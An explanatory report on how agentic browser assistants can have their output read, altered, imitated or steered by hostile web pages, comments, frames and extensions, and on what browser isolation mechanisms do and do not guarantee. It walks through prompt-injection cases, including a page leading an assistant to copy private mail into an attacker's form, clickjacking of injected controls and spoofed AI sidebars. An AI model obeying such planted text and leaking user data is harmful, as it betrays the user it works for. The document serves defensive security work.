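# Isolating AI Output from Untrusted Web Pages, Documents and Apps

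## What happens when an AI assistant's output appears beside content someone else controls?

An AI assistant in a browser, document editor or chat app shows its text next to content that other people wrote. It may summarise the web page on the screen or draft a reply in a webmail form. The assistant has usually read the surrounding content first, and sometimes it writes its answer directly into that content. Isolation here means software barriers that stop whoever controls the content from accessing or steering the assistant's output. Browsers have long separated websites in a similar way. Their central rule, the same-origin policy, dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. It stops a script on one site from reading or changing another site's content.

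A user might ask a browser assistant to sort some private mail, then open an unfamiliar page and ask for a summary of it. The text of the mail is still in the assistant's context. If the page belongs to an attacker, a passage on it can lead the assistant to include the mail in the summary and type the result into a form on the page, which sends it to the attacker. The browser would block a script on the page that tried to read the mailbox, but this attack needs no such script because the assistant itself copies the mail into the form.

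Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe a similar case, in which the attacker's page embeds a bank's page and the assistant summarises both. They note that the bank must allow other sites to embed its pages and the browser must send the user's login along, which is unusual on today's web. They are more worried about the reverse arrangement, in which a hostile advertisement embedded in a legitimate page uses the assistant to obtain text from the page around it.

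### Pages, frames and extensions

When a browser loads a page, it builds a tree of objects in memory, called the Document Object Model (DOM), and draws the screen from it. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, a reference page for web developers, explains that programs can change the tree and thereby the page's structure, style and content. These programs are scripts, mostly in JavaScript, that run inside the page. A script can read a paragraph, replace it, add another or wait for a click, regardless of who put the paragraph there. If an assistant writes its summary into the DOM, the summary becomes ordinary page content that these scripts can read and change.

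A frame is a web page embedded in another page. Advertisements often load in frames, and their origin differs from that of the surrounding page (an origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address). The same-origin policy prevents scripts in either page from accessing the other's DOM.

Extensions are programs that users add to their browser, and they can cross this line with the user's permission. They do so through content scripts, which can read a page, change it and pass information back to the extension, according to Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts*. Chrome runs each extension's content scripts in an "isolated world", where the page's scripts and other extensions can't access their variables. But the page and all the extensions share the DOM, so the isolated world protects an extension's code but does not protect a summary that the extension has placed in the page. An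 extension can instead show the summary in a side panel, which the browser draws beside the page. Chrome has supported this since version 114, according to Chrome for Developers' *chrome.sidePanel*.

### Agentic browsers and prompt injection

An agentic browser has an assistant that can read pages and, in many products, click, type and navigate. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are examples. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, reserves the term for products with a built-in assistant and calls an add-on with the same abilities an agentic extension. Here the term covers both because their parts are much alike. In a typical extension, the user types a request into a panel, which passes it to a background script. That script runs in its own process, separate from any web page, and sends the request to the language model. The model's reply may call for more page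 text or for an action such as a click, and the content script in the page then supplies the text or performs the action.

In an everyday example from Roesner and Kohlbrenner, a user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the assistant to send an email summarising the article. The assistant must read one site and act on another, a kind of traffic that browsers otherwise prevent. Designers allow it deliberately because, as the researchers point out, an assistant may need to see everything the user can see, across all origins, to be fully useful.

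The assistant also keeps an interaction history, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* as a record of the user's instructions, what the assistant observed and how it responded. Text from one page therefore remains available after the user moves to the next. They call the page that data comes from the "source" and the page it goes to the "sink", or in plainer terms, the "source page" and the "receiving page".

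Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. David C and others call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system. In direct prompt injection, the instruction arrives in the user's own message. On the web, the injected text can be in an article or a review. It can also be text that readers never see, such as the written description behind an image, as *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes.

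### The two directions of the problem

Output can be exposed, or an attacker can shape it. These are separate problems and they call for separate protections.

Exposed output is trusted text that appears where someone else's script can copy it, edit it or draw an imitation next to it. This can happen even when a summary is accurate and the user asked for it, and the user can cause it without an attacker's help. Wang and colleagues describe a page that embeds another site's page in a frame. The user asks the assistant to summarise what is on the screen and put the summary into a text box on the outer page. The assistant includes the framed content, so the outer site receives text from the framed site, although nobody planted anything or asked for a transfer.

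Attacker-shaped output is the reverse problem, in which hostile content influences text that appears in a trusted place. Even if a page's scripts cannot reach a side panel, the panel may display words that the page's owner in effect chose. Prompt injection is again only one way to do this, since a plain falsehood can be enough. Roesner and Kohlbrenner imagine a user who visits a fake bank site that lists a false telephone number. The assistant might recognise the fraud at the time. Later, when the number is one item among many in a long memory, the assistant may no longer be able to tell where it came from, and when the user asks for the bank's number, the false one appears in the assistant's own panel.

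A barrier around the display helps with exposure and does nothing about shaping. Moving an assistant from the page into a side panel is thus a real improvement, but only on one side of the problem. Many serious attacks need both directions at once, as the opening case did: hostile text shaped the summary, and the summary then landed in a hostile form. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) puts this in terms of two ingredients, a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. (OpenAI calls the way in a "source", which is not the source page of Wang and colleagues. In the opening case the source page is the mailbox, whereas the influence comes from the attacker's page.)

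### Four adversaries

The owner of the page has the most power over it and can choose its text, run scripts in it and decide what it embeds. Wang and colleagues put an attacker who has fully compromised someone else's page in the same class as the owner, which is sensible because the assistant cannot tell them apart.

A third party in a frame, typically an advertiser, controls only that frame, and the same-origin policy blocks its scripts from accessing the surrounding page. An assistant that reads the whole page, including its frames, also reads the advertisement. This gives the advertiser influence beyond its frame, which the browser had blocked.

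A user who can post comments, product reviews or direct messages on a page can usually add only text, not scripts. Such a user can do little to exploit exposed output unless the site has a flaw that lets posts run as code. But text is enough to shape the assistant's output, and it appears on a site that the victim has good reason to trust. The security firm Trail of Bits observes in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that any site that displays other people's content is open to this, including Wikipedia and LinkedIn. Someone who emails a document or edits a shared one is in much the same position.

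Another installed extension is the easiest adversary to overlook, because the page itself may be trustworthy. If the user has granted the extension access to the site, its content scripts can read and rewrite the same DOM that the assistant writes to. They can also add text for the assistant to read.

A person who posts a comment can do harm only if the model makes a mistake, but a page owner or a rival extension may be able to do harm even when the model works correctly, if the assistant writes its output where their scripts can reach it.

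### Four things a user can lose

Security analyses of AI agents usually list two assets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) names the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. Once a person reads the output and relies on it, it also matters whether the text is sound and whose text it is.

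- Secrecy of the output means that only the people for whom the assistant wrote it can read it. Example: the assistant places a summary of the user's mail in a web page, and a script in that page copies it.
- Integrity of the output means that no outsider has altered it, whether after the assistant wrote it or by tampering with how it came about. Example: another extension changes the account number in a payment message that the assistant has just drafted.
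- Authorship is the user's ability to tell who wrote what. Example: a page draws a box that looks just like the assistant's and asks the user for a password.
- Control is the user's say over what the assistant does next. Example: a comment under a forum post leads the assistant to send a message from the user's account.

The false telephone number shows that integrity and authorship can fail together. The number is wrong, and it appears to the user as the assistant's answer even though a fraudster supplied it. Trail of Bits makes the related point that planted text can put false information into a chat without the user noticing, and that this information may influence later decisions.

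Loss of control is potentially the most serious of the four because it can cause the others. Computer security has long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which a less privileged party tricks a program into misusing its privileges. *The Verifiable Action Card* calls the agentic browser a textbook case. Such a browser holds the user's cookies, open sessions and stored credentials, so even when an attacker is directing it, its requests appear to any website to come from the user.

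### Why the model cannot be the boundary

Developers train models to take instructions from the user and treat everything on web pages as information, but the model receives both in the same input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as one continuous stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Tags divide the stream into roles. The model should treat text tagged as outside material as information, not instructions, but it has no built-in mechanism that enforces this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

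Older systems had the same weakness and fixed it by separating commands from data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. The industry ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so the database can never interpret that text as a command.

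David C argues that this fix does not work for language models. A database engine can enforce a distinction between commands and data because it processes them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Narisetty and colleagues add that ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates instructions from statements.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a proof. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same whether the developer or a stranger typed the token. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve when classifying one such representation as trusted or untrusted is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much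 the distributions of trusted and untrusted representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best detector still errs one time in a hundred, and an attacker can choose words to aim for the overlap.

Instructions and data clearly overlap in the raw embeddings, since they share a vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where context also affects the representation, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without deriving it. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect separation, but their theorem does not predict how often a particular model will fail. They also exclude models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, and systems in which an outside program decides which actions to permit. Current models use a single stream, but this may change, as researchers are experimenting with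 architectures that give each kind of input its own stream, for instance in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026).

Views differ on how far training can protect a model from manipulation. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee does, while David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection. Under either view, training alone does not create a security boundary, because even when failures are rare, an attacker can try again and the same planted text can reach many users. OpenAI recommends designs that limit the damage when manipulation succeeds, and compares the assistant to a customer service agent whose refunds are capped by a separate system. David C cites a rule from a public exchange between two developers that a model processing a party's information should have no more privileges than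 that party. Ordinary software around the model therefore has to control where text may appear and which actions may follow, whatever the model has just read.

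## What do the same-origin policy, sandboxed frames and content security policies each guarantee?

Browsers separate web content mainly through three mechanisms. The browser applies the same-origin policy to every page by default. A page that embeds a frame can sandbox it, and a site can send a content security policy (CSP) with each of its pages. Who sets a protection matters, because a mechanism that protects a careful website may do nothing for an assistant that writes into someone else's website.

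### Origins

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the Internet standards document on the subject, defines an origin as the combination of a scheme, host and port. The scheme is the protocol at the start of an address, usually http or its encrypted version, https. The host is the server's full name. The port is a number that most addresses leave out, in which case the browser uses the default, 80 for http and 443 for https. Two pages have the same origin only if all three parts are identical. The path, meaning the rest of the address, doesn't matter.

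Wang and colleagues compare four addresses with http://www.example.com/dir/page.html, whose origin is (http, www.example.com, 80).

| Second page | Its origin | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Another file in the same folder | (http, www.example.com, 80) | Yes |
| The same path over an encrypted connection | (https, www.example.com, 443) | No: scheme and port differ |
| The same path on the host without "www" | (http, example.com, 80) | No: host differs |
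| The same path on port 8080 | (http, www.example.com, 8080) | No: port differs |

Barth explains that an origin includes the scheme because otherwise someone who controls the network could tamper with the unencrypted version of a site and use it to attack the encrypted one. It includes the full host name because hosts under one domain often belong to different people. At many universities, students publish pages on the main host while the grading system has its own host, and a student's page should not have access to the grades. But the students' pages differ from one another only in their paths, so they share one origin and have no protection from each other. A chat app would have the same weakness if it served uploaded web pages from the host that serves its conversations.

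A script takes its origin from the page that runs it, wherever the file came from. If a news site loads an analytics script from another company's server, that script has the news site's full authority, including access to any summary an assistant has written into the page. An image has no such authority, which is why Barth considers it less risky to serve untrusted material as an image than as a web page. If a site carelessly mixes a visitor's text into its own page, the text may run as a script with the site's authority, a flaw known as cross-site scripting.

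When the browser has no host to assign content to, it gives the content a unique identifier that matches no other page's origin. The HTML standard calls this an opaque origin. Every opaque origin becomes "null" when written as text.

### Reading, sending and embedding

The same-origin policy mainly restricts reading. It keeps scripts out of another origin's DOM. It also stops them from reading the response to a request they send to another origin, unless the other server opts in, for example through the Cross-Origin Resource Sharing standard.

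The same-origin policy mostly allows a page to send data to other sites. A page may submit a form to any site, and it may request an image from any server, with any text in the image's address. Unless the other site forbids it, a page can also show that site's pages in a frame, display its images and run its scripts. These permissions expose a little information, such as the height and width of another site's image. They also allow cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page sends a request that the receiving site accepts as the user's own. Barth notes that a browser that blocked all requests to other origins would also stop users from following links.

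Because sending is so free, a script that can read an assistant's summary can also pass it to any server.

The policy also controls only whether a script may read something, not where the text goes afterwards. Barth records that some early browsers tried other models, including taint tracking, which follows sensitive data as it moves through a program, but these were difficult to implement at the time. Controlling only access has worked tolerably for scripts, which seldom have legitimate access to several sites at once, but assistants often have such access.

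Barth also warns designers against giving a privilege to one page but not to another of the same origin. The second page can usually obtain the privilege anyway, because nothing isolates it from the first. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to parts of a single page.

### Site isolation

The browser's own code enforces the same-origin policy, so the policy holds only as long as that code works. For many years browsers often ran pages from several sites in one operating-system process, where they shared memory. An attacker could use a bug in the part of the browser that draws pages to take over the process and read the other sites' data directly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that allowed a script to infer the contents of its process's memory even without such a bug.

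Browsers respond to both threats with site isolation, which gives each site its own process. The operating system keeps the processes' memory separate. An embedded frame from another site also gets a separate process, even though it appears in the same page. A more privileged part of the browser checks which site a process belongs to before giving that process cookies or stored data. Chrome turned site isolation on by default for desktop users in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2021.

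A site is larger than an origin. It consists of the scheme and the registered domain, so www.example.edu and grades.example.edu are two origins but one site, and they may share a process. Barth advises against using the registered domain as the same-origin policy's boundary, partly because browsers need a list of public suffixes (such as .co.uk) to identify it, and such lists are hard to keep current. Browsers still use sites to separate processes because older pages on related hosts could both enable access to each other's DOM, which is only practical within one process.

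An extension's content script runs in the same process as the page it works on, so site isolation does not separate the page's memory from data the script holds, such as text that an assistant is about to insert.

### Messages between pages

Pages of different origins sometimes need to communicate. For example, a shop that embeds another company's payment form may need to know when the customer has paid. Browsers provide the postMessage function for this, which Barth lists as a deliberate exception to the same-origin policy. It lets one page send a message that the other can act on or ignore, without giving either page access to the other's DOM.

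Two checks make the exchange safe, but the developers on each side have to use them. The sender names the origin it expects the receiver to have, and the browser drops the message if the receiving window now holds a page from a different origin. The browser also labels each message with the sender's origin, which scripts cannot forge, and the receiving script should compare this with the origins it trusts. A sender can turn off the first check by specifying "any origin". If the receiver skips the second, any page that can get a reference to its window, for instance by embedding it, can send it commands.

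Opaque origins complicate both checks. Messages from frames with opaque origins all arrive with the origin "null", so a receiver cannot distinguish two sandboxed frames by origin and has to check which window sent the message. A sender cannot specify an opaque origin as the target, so it must allow any origin and make sure by other means that the frame still contains the right page.

Even a perfect origin check identifies only the page that sent a message. If that page passes on a stranger's comment, the comment arrives with the page's origin.

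### Sandboxed frames

An ordinary frame from another origin cannot read the page around it, but it can still run scripts, submit forms and open windows. A page that embeds something it does not trust can take these powers away with the sandbox attribute. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, the relevant part of the HTML standard, defines the attribute. (WHATWG is the group that maintains the standard.)

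When a frame has the `sandbox` attribute with no values, the browser gives its content an opaque origin. It also disables scripts, forms and pop-up windows and prevents links from changing any page outside the frame. The opaque origin matters most when the content comes from the embedding site itself. WHATWG's example is a blog that puts each reader's comment in a sandboxed frame. A script hidden in a comment would otherwise have the blog's authority, but the sandbox stops it from running. Even if the script did run, its origin would not match the blog's.

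The embedding page can restore powers one at a time with "allow" flags. These are the main ones:

- allow-scripts lets the content run scripts.
- allow-same-origin gives the content its real origin back. Despite the name, this does not make it share an origin with the embedding page, unless it comes from the same scheme, host and port.
- allow-forms lets the content submit forms.
- allow-popups lets it open new windows. These stay sandboxed unless the page adds allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox.
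- allow-top-navigation lets it send the whole tab to another address. A stricter version requires that the user has just interacted with the content.
- allow-downloads and allow-modals permit downloads and dialog boxes. For the browser's simple alert and password-style prompts, the content must also have the same origin as the page in the tab, so a frame with an opaque origin cannot show them.

WHATWG warns against combining allow-scripts with allow-same-origin when the framed page has the same origin as the page around it. The framed page's scripts can then use the outer page's DOM to delete the frame's sandbox attribute and reload the frame. Since the browser reads the attribute only when the frame loads a page, the reloaded page runs without the sandbox's restrictions.

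The same combination is reasonable for content from another domain. WHATWG gives the example of an embedded map that needs to run scripts and communicate with its own server. The map's real origin differs from the outer page's, so the same-origin policy stops it from changing the attribute, while the sandbox still blocks pop-ups. A developer who wants to run untrusted code from the site's own server can use allow-scripts alone, which leaves the code with an opaque origin. AI chat apps use frames of this general kind to run model-written code.

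WHATWG still recommends serving hostile files from a separate domain, because an attacker may persuade the user to open such a file directly in a tab. The frame's sandbox would not apply there, and a file on the main domain would have the site's full authority. The server can also send the sandbox restrictions in the file's CSP, so that they apply wherever the file opens.

Restrictions add up when frames are nested. If an outer frame forbids scripts, a page inside it cannot allow them in a frame that it embeds, so content cannot escape its restrictions by embedding another copy of itself.

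None of these flags restricts ordinary network requests. A frame with every restriction in place can still load an image from any server, and the image's address can contain text. A site needs a CSP to control these requests.

### Content security policies

A CSP is a list of rules that a server normally sends in the header of its response, before the page itself. The browser then enforces the rules on that page. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, presents it as a second line of defence for sites that already clean the text they receive. Each rule, or directive, governs one kind of behaviour:

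- script-src limits which scripts may run.
- img-src limits the servers from which the page may load images.
- connect-src limits the connections that scripts may open to send or receive data.
- form-action limits where the page's forms may send their contents.
- frame-ancestors limits which other pages may embed this one.
- sandbox applies the restrictions of a sandboxed frame to the page.

The default-src directive is the fallback for scripts, images, connections and other resources that have no rule of their own. It does not cover form-action or frame-ancestors. If a developer sets only default-src to "none", any site can still embed the page.

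A site can write script-src as a list of approved servers, but W3C calls such lists brittle and hard to maintain. It recommends nonces or hashes. A nonce is a random value, which should be at least 128 bits long, that the server generates afresh for every response. The server puts the nonce in the policy and on each script element it means to run, and the browser refuses script elements without it. An attacker who manages to insert a script into the page cannot guess the value, so the script stays inert. (A hash works similarly but identifies an approved script by its exact contents.)

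If a chat app mistakenly inserts a script from a model's reply into the page, a nonce-based content security policy stops the script from running. The policy doesn't block the reply's text, so any false statements in it still appear.

Nonces don't stop a site's own approved script from passing an untrusted string to a browser function that turns strings into markup or code. Trusted Types, a companion mechanism, addresses this. The reference page *Content Security Policy (CSP)* lists its two directives, require-trusted-types-for and trusted-types. The first makes these functions reject plain strings and accept only special objects. Small pieces of the site's own code, called policies, create these objects, normally after cleaning the text. The second directive limits which policies may exist. A reviewer can then check a few policies instead of every line that handles text, but the protection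 depends on how well those policies clean it. A policy that lets images through will also let through an image whose address contains private information.

Adding another CSP to a page can only tighten the rules, because every request must satisfy all of the page's policies. A frame whose content the page supplies directly, as in the blog example, gets a copy of the page's policies, so model-written code cannot escape a chat app's policy just by creating such a frame.

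### Exits that a CSP leaves open

A CSP can prevent a page from leaking data only if it covers every route by which data could leave. W3C points out that a policy is only as strong as its most permissive directive. For example, a policy that allows only images, but from any server, still lets the page send data to any server in the URLs of images it requests.

Some routes have no adequate directive. The most obvious is ordinary navigation, where the user follows a link or a script sends the tab to a new address, which can contain data. No current directive restricts where a page may navigate, except form-action, which covers only forms. The sandbox can stop a frame from navigating the whole tab, but the frame can still navigate itself unless the page around it restricts which addresses its frames may load.

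Standards writers once proposed a CSP directive, navigate-to, to restrict where a page can navigate. Eriksson and Sabelfeld tested it in *AutoNav* and found that it introduced new vulnerabilities. The directive is no longer in the CSP draft. A contributor to a later debate recalled that it could reveal information about other sites through their redirects.

That debate began when yoavweiss (2024), in *CSP and data exfiltration*, asked the W3C's web security group to make preventing leaks an explicit goal of CSP. Another contributor, arturjanc, replied that this would require three changes. CSP would have to cover all network requests, including the early lookups that browsers make to speed up links and the direct connections used for video calls. Browsers would have to restrict how documents pass data to each other, such as through postMessage. They would also have to close covert channels,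 in which one page signals to another by, for example, varying its use of the processor. He called the effort "an all-or-nothing proposition" and saw no realistic way to close the covert channels.

Others disagreed. ArcEglos, who works on Anthropic's Claude app, thought that closing the first two groups would still make attacks much harder. This seems right for developers who want to reduce their losses. But closing those groups does not give a guarantee, and arturjanc's objection still applies to anyone who claims one.

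AI weakens another of arturjanc's assumptions. He argued that leak prevention matters only when an attacker can run scripts in the page, because inserted markup generally can't collect the page's secrets and put them in a request. ArcEglos pointed out that a model has already read the secrets and may write them into the code itself. It may also write them into a plain link or image address in its reply. Banning scripts can't prevent the model from collecting the secrets, because it does so before the browser receives the reply.

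Google has meanwhile built a separate mechanism. West, in *Connection Allowlists*, proposes a single list of addresses a page may connect to, whatever the type of request. He argues that CSP's separate rules for images, fonts and scripts are the wrong way to prevent leaks, since a secret can leak equally well through any of them. The list also covers navigation, redirects and video-call connections, according to Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026), which names AI-generated code as a main use. Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) reports that the feature arrived in Chrome 152. Other browsers may take longer, as West (2026) wrote in February that neither Apple nor Mozilla had formally responded to his requests for a position.

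West acknowledges that the list does not cover postMessage. It also applies to one document at a time, so a script may be able to use another page of the same origin that has a looser list. He suggests sandboxing the document to give it an opaque origin, which no other page shares.

### Whom each mechanism restrains

The sandbox restricts the framed content but not the embedding page, which can still load something else into the frame, shrink it, cover it or remove it. CSP mostly restricts the page that sends it, so a hostile owner can omit it. The exception is frame-ancestors, which lets a page restrict who may embed it. A bank can use it to prevent an attacker's page from showing the bank's page in a frame, so an assistant that looks at the attacker's page can't read the bank's page there.

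Newer proposals give pages more control over what they embed. A W3C draft on embedded enforcement, *Content Security Policy* (2026), lets a page impose CSP requirements on a frame. *Intent to Prototype*, an announcement from Chrome's developers, describes the same idea for connection allowlists, where the browser loads framed content only if it accepts the restriction. Both would help a chat app contain a third party's interface. They would not protect an assistant whose output appears inside an attacker's page, because the attacker controls the embedding page.

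When an assistant extension writes a summary of the user's mail into an untrusted page, the same-origin policy does not protect the summary from the page's scripts, because both belong to the same origin. A malicious owner has no reason to send a content security policy (CSP). Even an honest site's CSP would not restrict another extension, because W3C advises browsers not to let a page's policy interfere with extensions, and Chrome makes exceptions for them.

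The extension can stop the page's scripts from reading the summary by putting it in a frame with a different origin. A sandbox attribute on the frame would only limit what the assistant's own interface can do.

These mechanisms give more protection when the site is honest and only a commenter is hostile. A carefully written content security policy stops the comment from running as a script, so the commenter cannot read the summary. But no browser mechanism marks which passages in the DOM came from the commenter and which came from the site's owner.

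The table shows how each of the three mechanisms affects the four losses. It applies when the assistant's output is in a page or frame with its own origin. If the output is in a hostile page's DOM, none of the three protects it from that page's scripts.

| What the user can lose | Same-origin policy | Sandboxed frame | Content security policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the output | Stops other origins' scripts from reading it. Does not stop the page that contains it from sending it out. | Stops sandboxed content from reading output in the page around it, if the flags are right. | Limits where the page can send data. Navigation and some other routes stay open. |
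| Integrity of the output | Stops other origins' scripts from changing it. Has no effect on what the model read beforehand. | Stops sandboxed content from changing output outside the frame. | Nonces and Trusted Types help to keep inserted scripts from running. False statements pass, and so do changes by extensions. |
| Authorship | Lets a receiver check which origin sent a message. Does not show who wrote a passage in a page. | Blocks pop-ups and simple dialogs by default. The content can still draw an imitation inside its frame. | frame-ancestors stops unapproved sites from embedding the real interface. They can still copy its appearance. |
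| Control over the assistant | Stops a page's scripts from operating another origin's page directly. Does not stop its text from steering an assistant that reads it. | Limits what framed code can do itself. An assistant may still follow text in the frame. | Limits some results, such as where a form can send data. Does not affect which instructions the model follows. |

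## Can a hostile page read, alter or imitate what an assistant displays?

The answer depends mainly on where the assistant displays its output. An extension can write a summary straight into the web page, or into a partly separate branch of the page called a shadow root. It can also load the summary in a frame that has the extension's own origin, or show it in a side panel. Browser makers can also have the browser's own code draw the text outside any web page, as it does for permission prompts.

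Suppose a user is reading an unfamiliar forum and asks an assistant to summarise the morning's private mail. The forum's hostile owner controls every script on the page. Nothing on the forum manipulates the model, and the summary is accurate. Only the location of the summary varies.

### Inside the page

In the simplest design, the assistant's content script adds the summary to the forum page as a new paragraph. The script runs in an isolated world, which keeps its variables separate from the page's. In an example from Chrome for Developers, a page and a content script each define a variable called "greeting", one in English and one in Spanish, and neither overwrites the other. Each script then attaches a response to the same button. When the user clicks it, both greetings appear, because the scripts share the button but keep separate variables.

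The mail summary starts as a private variable in the content script and is then inserted into the page as a paragraph, which the forum's scripts can read and change. Those scripts can register with the browser to be notified of changes to the DOM, so they don't have to keep checking for the summary, and the forum needs no permission from the user to do any of this.

An extension's developer can also give up the separation by running a script in what Chrome calls the main world, alongside the page's own scripts. A hostile page can then interfere with the script's variables too.

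A shadow root is a small DOM tree that a script attaches to one element of the page. Developers use shadow roots for components such as date pickers, so that the rest of the page does not accidentally restyle or break them. If the root is "open", any script on the page can get it from the element and read everything inside. If it is "closed", the browser blocks that access, so the forum cannot read the summary in the ordinary way. But closed roots are meant for organizing code and are not a security boundary, and the summary still has the forum's origin. The forum also controls the element that carries the root and can make that element transparent or remove it. Chrome provides a function that lets other extensions' content scripts open closed roots.

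If the extension shows the summary in a frame whose page loads from the extension's own package, that page has the extension's origin, so the forum's scripts cannot read or rewrite the summary. But the forum still controls the frame, as any embedding page does, and can make it transparent or replace it with a lookalike.

Another weakness of these frames is that the developer must declare the extension file they display "web-accessible". Chrome for Developers warns that this also exposes the file to scripts on the site. The developer can limit which sites have this access, but a page on one of those sites may be able to load the assistant's interface at any time. The file normally contains only the empty interface, so loading it reveals no mail, but any buttons in it would be open to the tricks described below.

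### Beside the page

A browser gives each web page a rectangle of the window and does not let it draw anywhere else. A side panel is outside this rectangle. The page's scripts cannot access the panel's DOM, move the panel or cover it. They can still draw a fake panel along the edge of the page's own rectangle.

The content of a side panel is usually a web page too, with its own DOM. Interface elements that the browser's own code draws, such as permission prompts, have no DOM that a page or an extension can reach. Extension developers can make little use of these elements, though. For example, they can open an alert box with a short message, but not a window with a long formatted summary. A hostile page can open the same kind of alert box with its own wording, so even here the user cannot rely on appearance alone.

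The table shows what the forum's scripts can do to the summary in each place.

| Where the summary appears | Read it | Change it | Hide or cover it | Imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page's DOM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow root | Yes if open. Not by ordinary means if closed, but with no security guarantee. | Same as for reading | Yes | Yes |
| Extension-origin frame | No | No, but they can replace the whole frame | Yes | Yes |
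| Side panel | No | No | No | Yes, within the page's own area |
| Browser-drawn interface | No | No | No | Partly: a lookalike within the page's area, or an alert box of the same kind |

The frame brings the biggest improvement in secrecy, and the side panel brings the biggest improvement in visibility. No placement prevents imitation, because a page can copy anything that fits in its own area of the window. A sign that users can trust therefore has to be outside that area, for instance in the browser's toolbar.

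### Controls that a page can make invisible

The closest measurements of what hostile pages do to injected interfaces come from password managers. These extensions also insert their own controls into other people's pages, typically a small menu under a login field that offers to fill in a saved password. In August 2025 the security researcher Marek Tóth presented tests of 11 popular password managers at the DEF CON conference. A script on a hostile page could make the menu invisible but still clickable. A user trying to close a cookie banner would then click the menu instead, and the extension would fill in the data.

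This kind of trick is called clickjacking. In the older form, the attacker's page embeds another website in a transparent frame, which that website can prevent by forbidding other sites to embed it. This defence does not help a password manager, because its own extension places the menu in the hostile page. CERT/CC's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025), a note from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, attributes the problem to the trust between a web page and the interface elements that an extension injects into it.

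All 11 password managers were susceptible, according to the security news site The Hacker News. One click could expose a stored login in 10 of them and a one-time login code in 9, and in some scenarios an attacker could also exploit passkey sign-in in 8. The attacker needed only a page that the user would visit and click on, with no extension or permission. To steal a login, the attacker also had to find a flaw in the site it belonged to, because password managers fill in a login only on that site. They filled it in on all of the site's subdomains, however, so a flaw in any one of them was enough. Personal details such as a name and address aren't tied to a site, so an attacker could use any hostile page to get them.

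When The Hacker News reported the results, six vendors had not released a fix: 1Password, Apple, Bitwarden, Enpass, LastPass and LogMeOnce. Bitwarden released one shortly afterwards. 1Password and LastPass had classified the report as "informative", meaning they did not treat it as a flaw to repair. 1Password says that its extension works in the same visual space as the page, and that each of the several technical defences it tried either missed some attacks or broke legitimate sites. It concluded that there is "no comprehensive technical fix".

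1Password relied on a confirmation step instead. It already showed an alert box before filling in card details, which a page cannot hide because the browser draws it. Version 8.11.7.2 let users turn on the same alert for other kinds of data. With the alert on, the click that approves filling moves from the first row of the table to the last. Users who didn't turn it on could still give away personal details with one click on a hostile page. In October 2025 CERT/CC still described browsers and password managers as "variably exposed" and wrote that no single party could eliminate the problem.

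Advice on what users should do in the meantime also differed. The Hacker News advised them to switch off automatic filling and to copy and paste their passwords. 1Password thought this would be worse for most people, because they may paste a password into a fake site, whereas the extension checks the address first. Tóth suggested a setting in Chromium-based browsers that gives an extension access to a page only when the user clicks the extension's icon. This setting would also help with an AI extension, because it keeps the extension's controls off pages where the user has not asked for them.

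Tóth's figures are evidence about injected interfaces. He did not test AI products, so the figures don't estimate how many AI assistants have this weakness. He said the technique is general and applies to other types of extension. This follows from how the DOM works, since an assistant that draws a "Send" or "Approve" button in a page gives that page the same opportunity. Displayed text may be more exposed in an assistant than in a password manager. The password manager holds the password back until someone clicks, but the page's scripts can read a summary in its DOM immediately.

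### Fake sidebars

An attacker who cannot reach the real side panel can display a fake one. SquareX, which sells browser security software, built an extension that adds a copy of the AI sidebar to the pages a user opens. The company demonstrated the copy in Comet and ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, and its *AI Sidebar Spoofing* reports that the copy also worked in Brave, Edge and Firefox.

The copy is convincing because it passes the user's questions to a real language model and displays the replies, as Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* explains. It alters the replies only on subjects the attacker chose in advance. In one demonstration, a user asked how to sell cryptocurrency and received sensible instructions with a link to a fake login page. In another, the steps for installing a program were correct except for a command that gave the attacker remote access to the computer.

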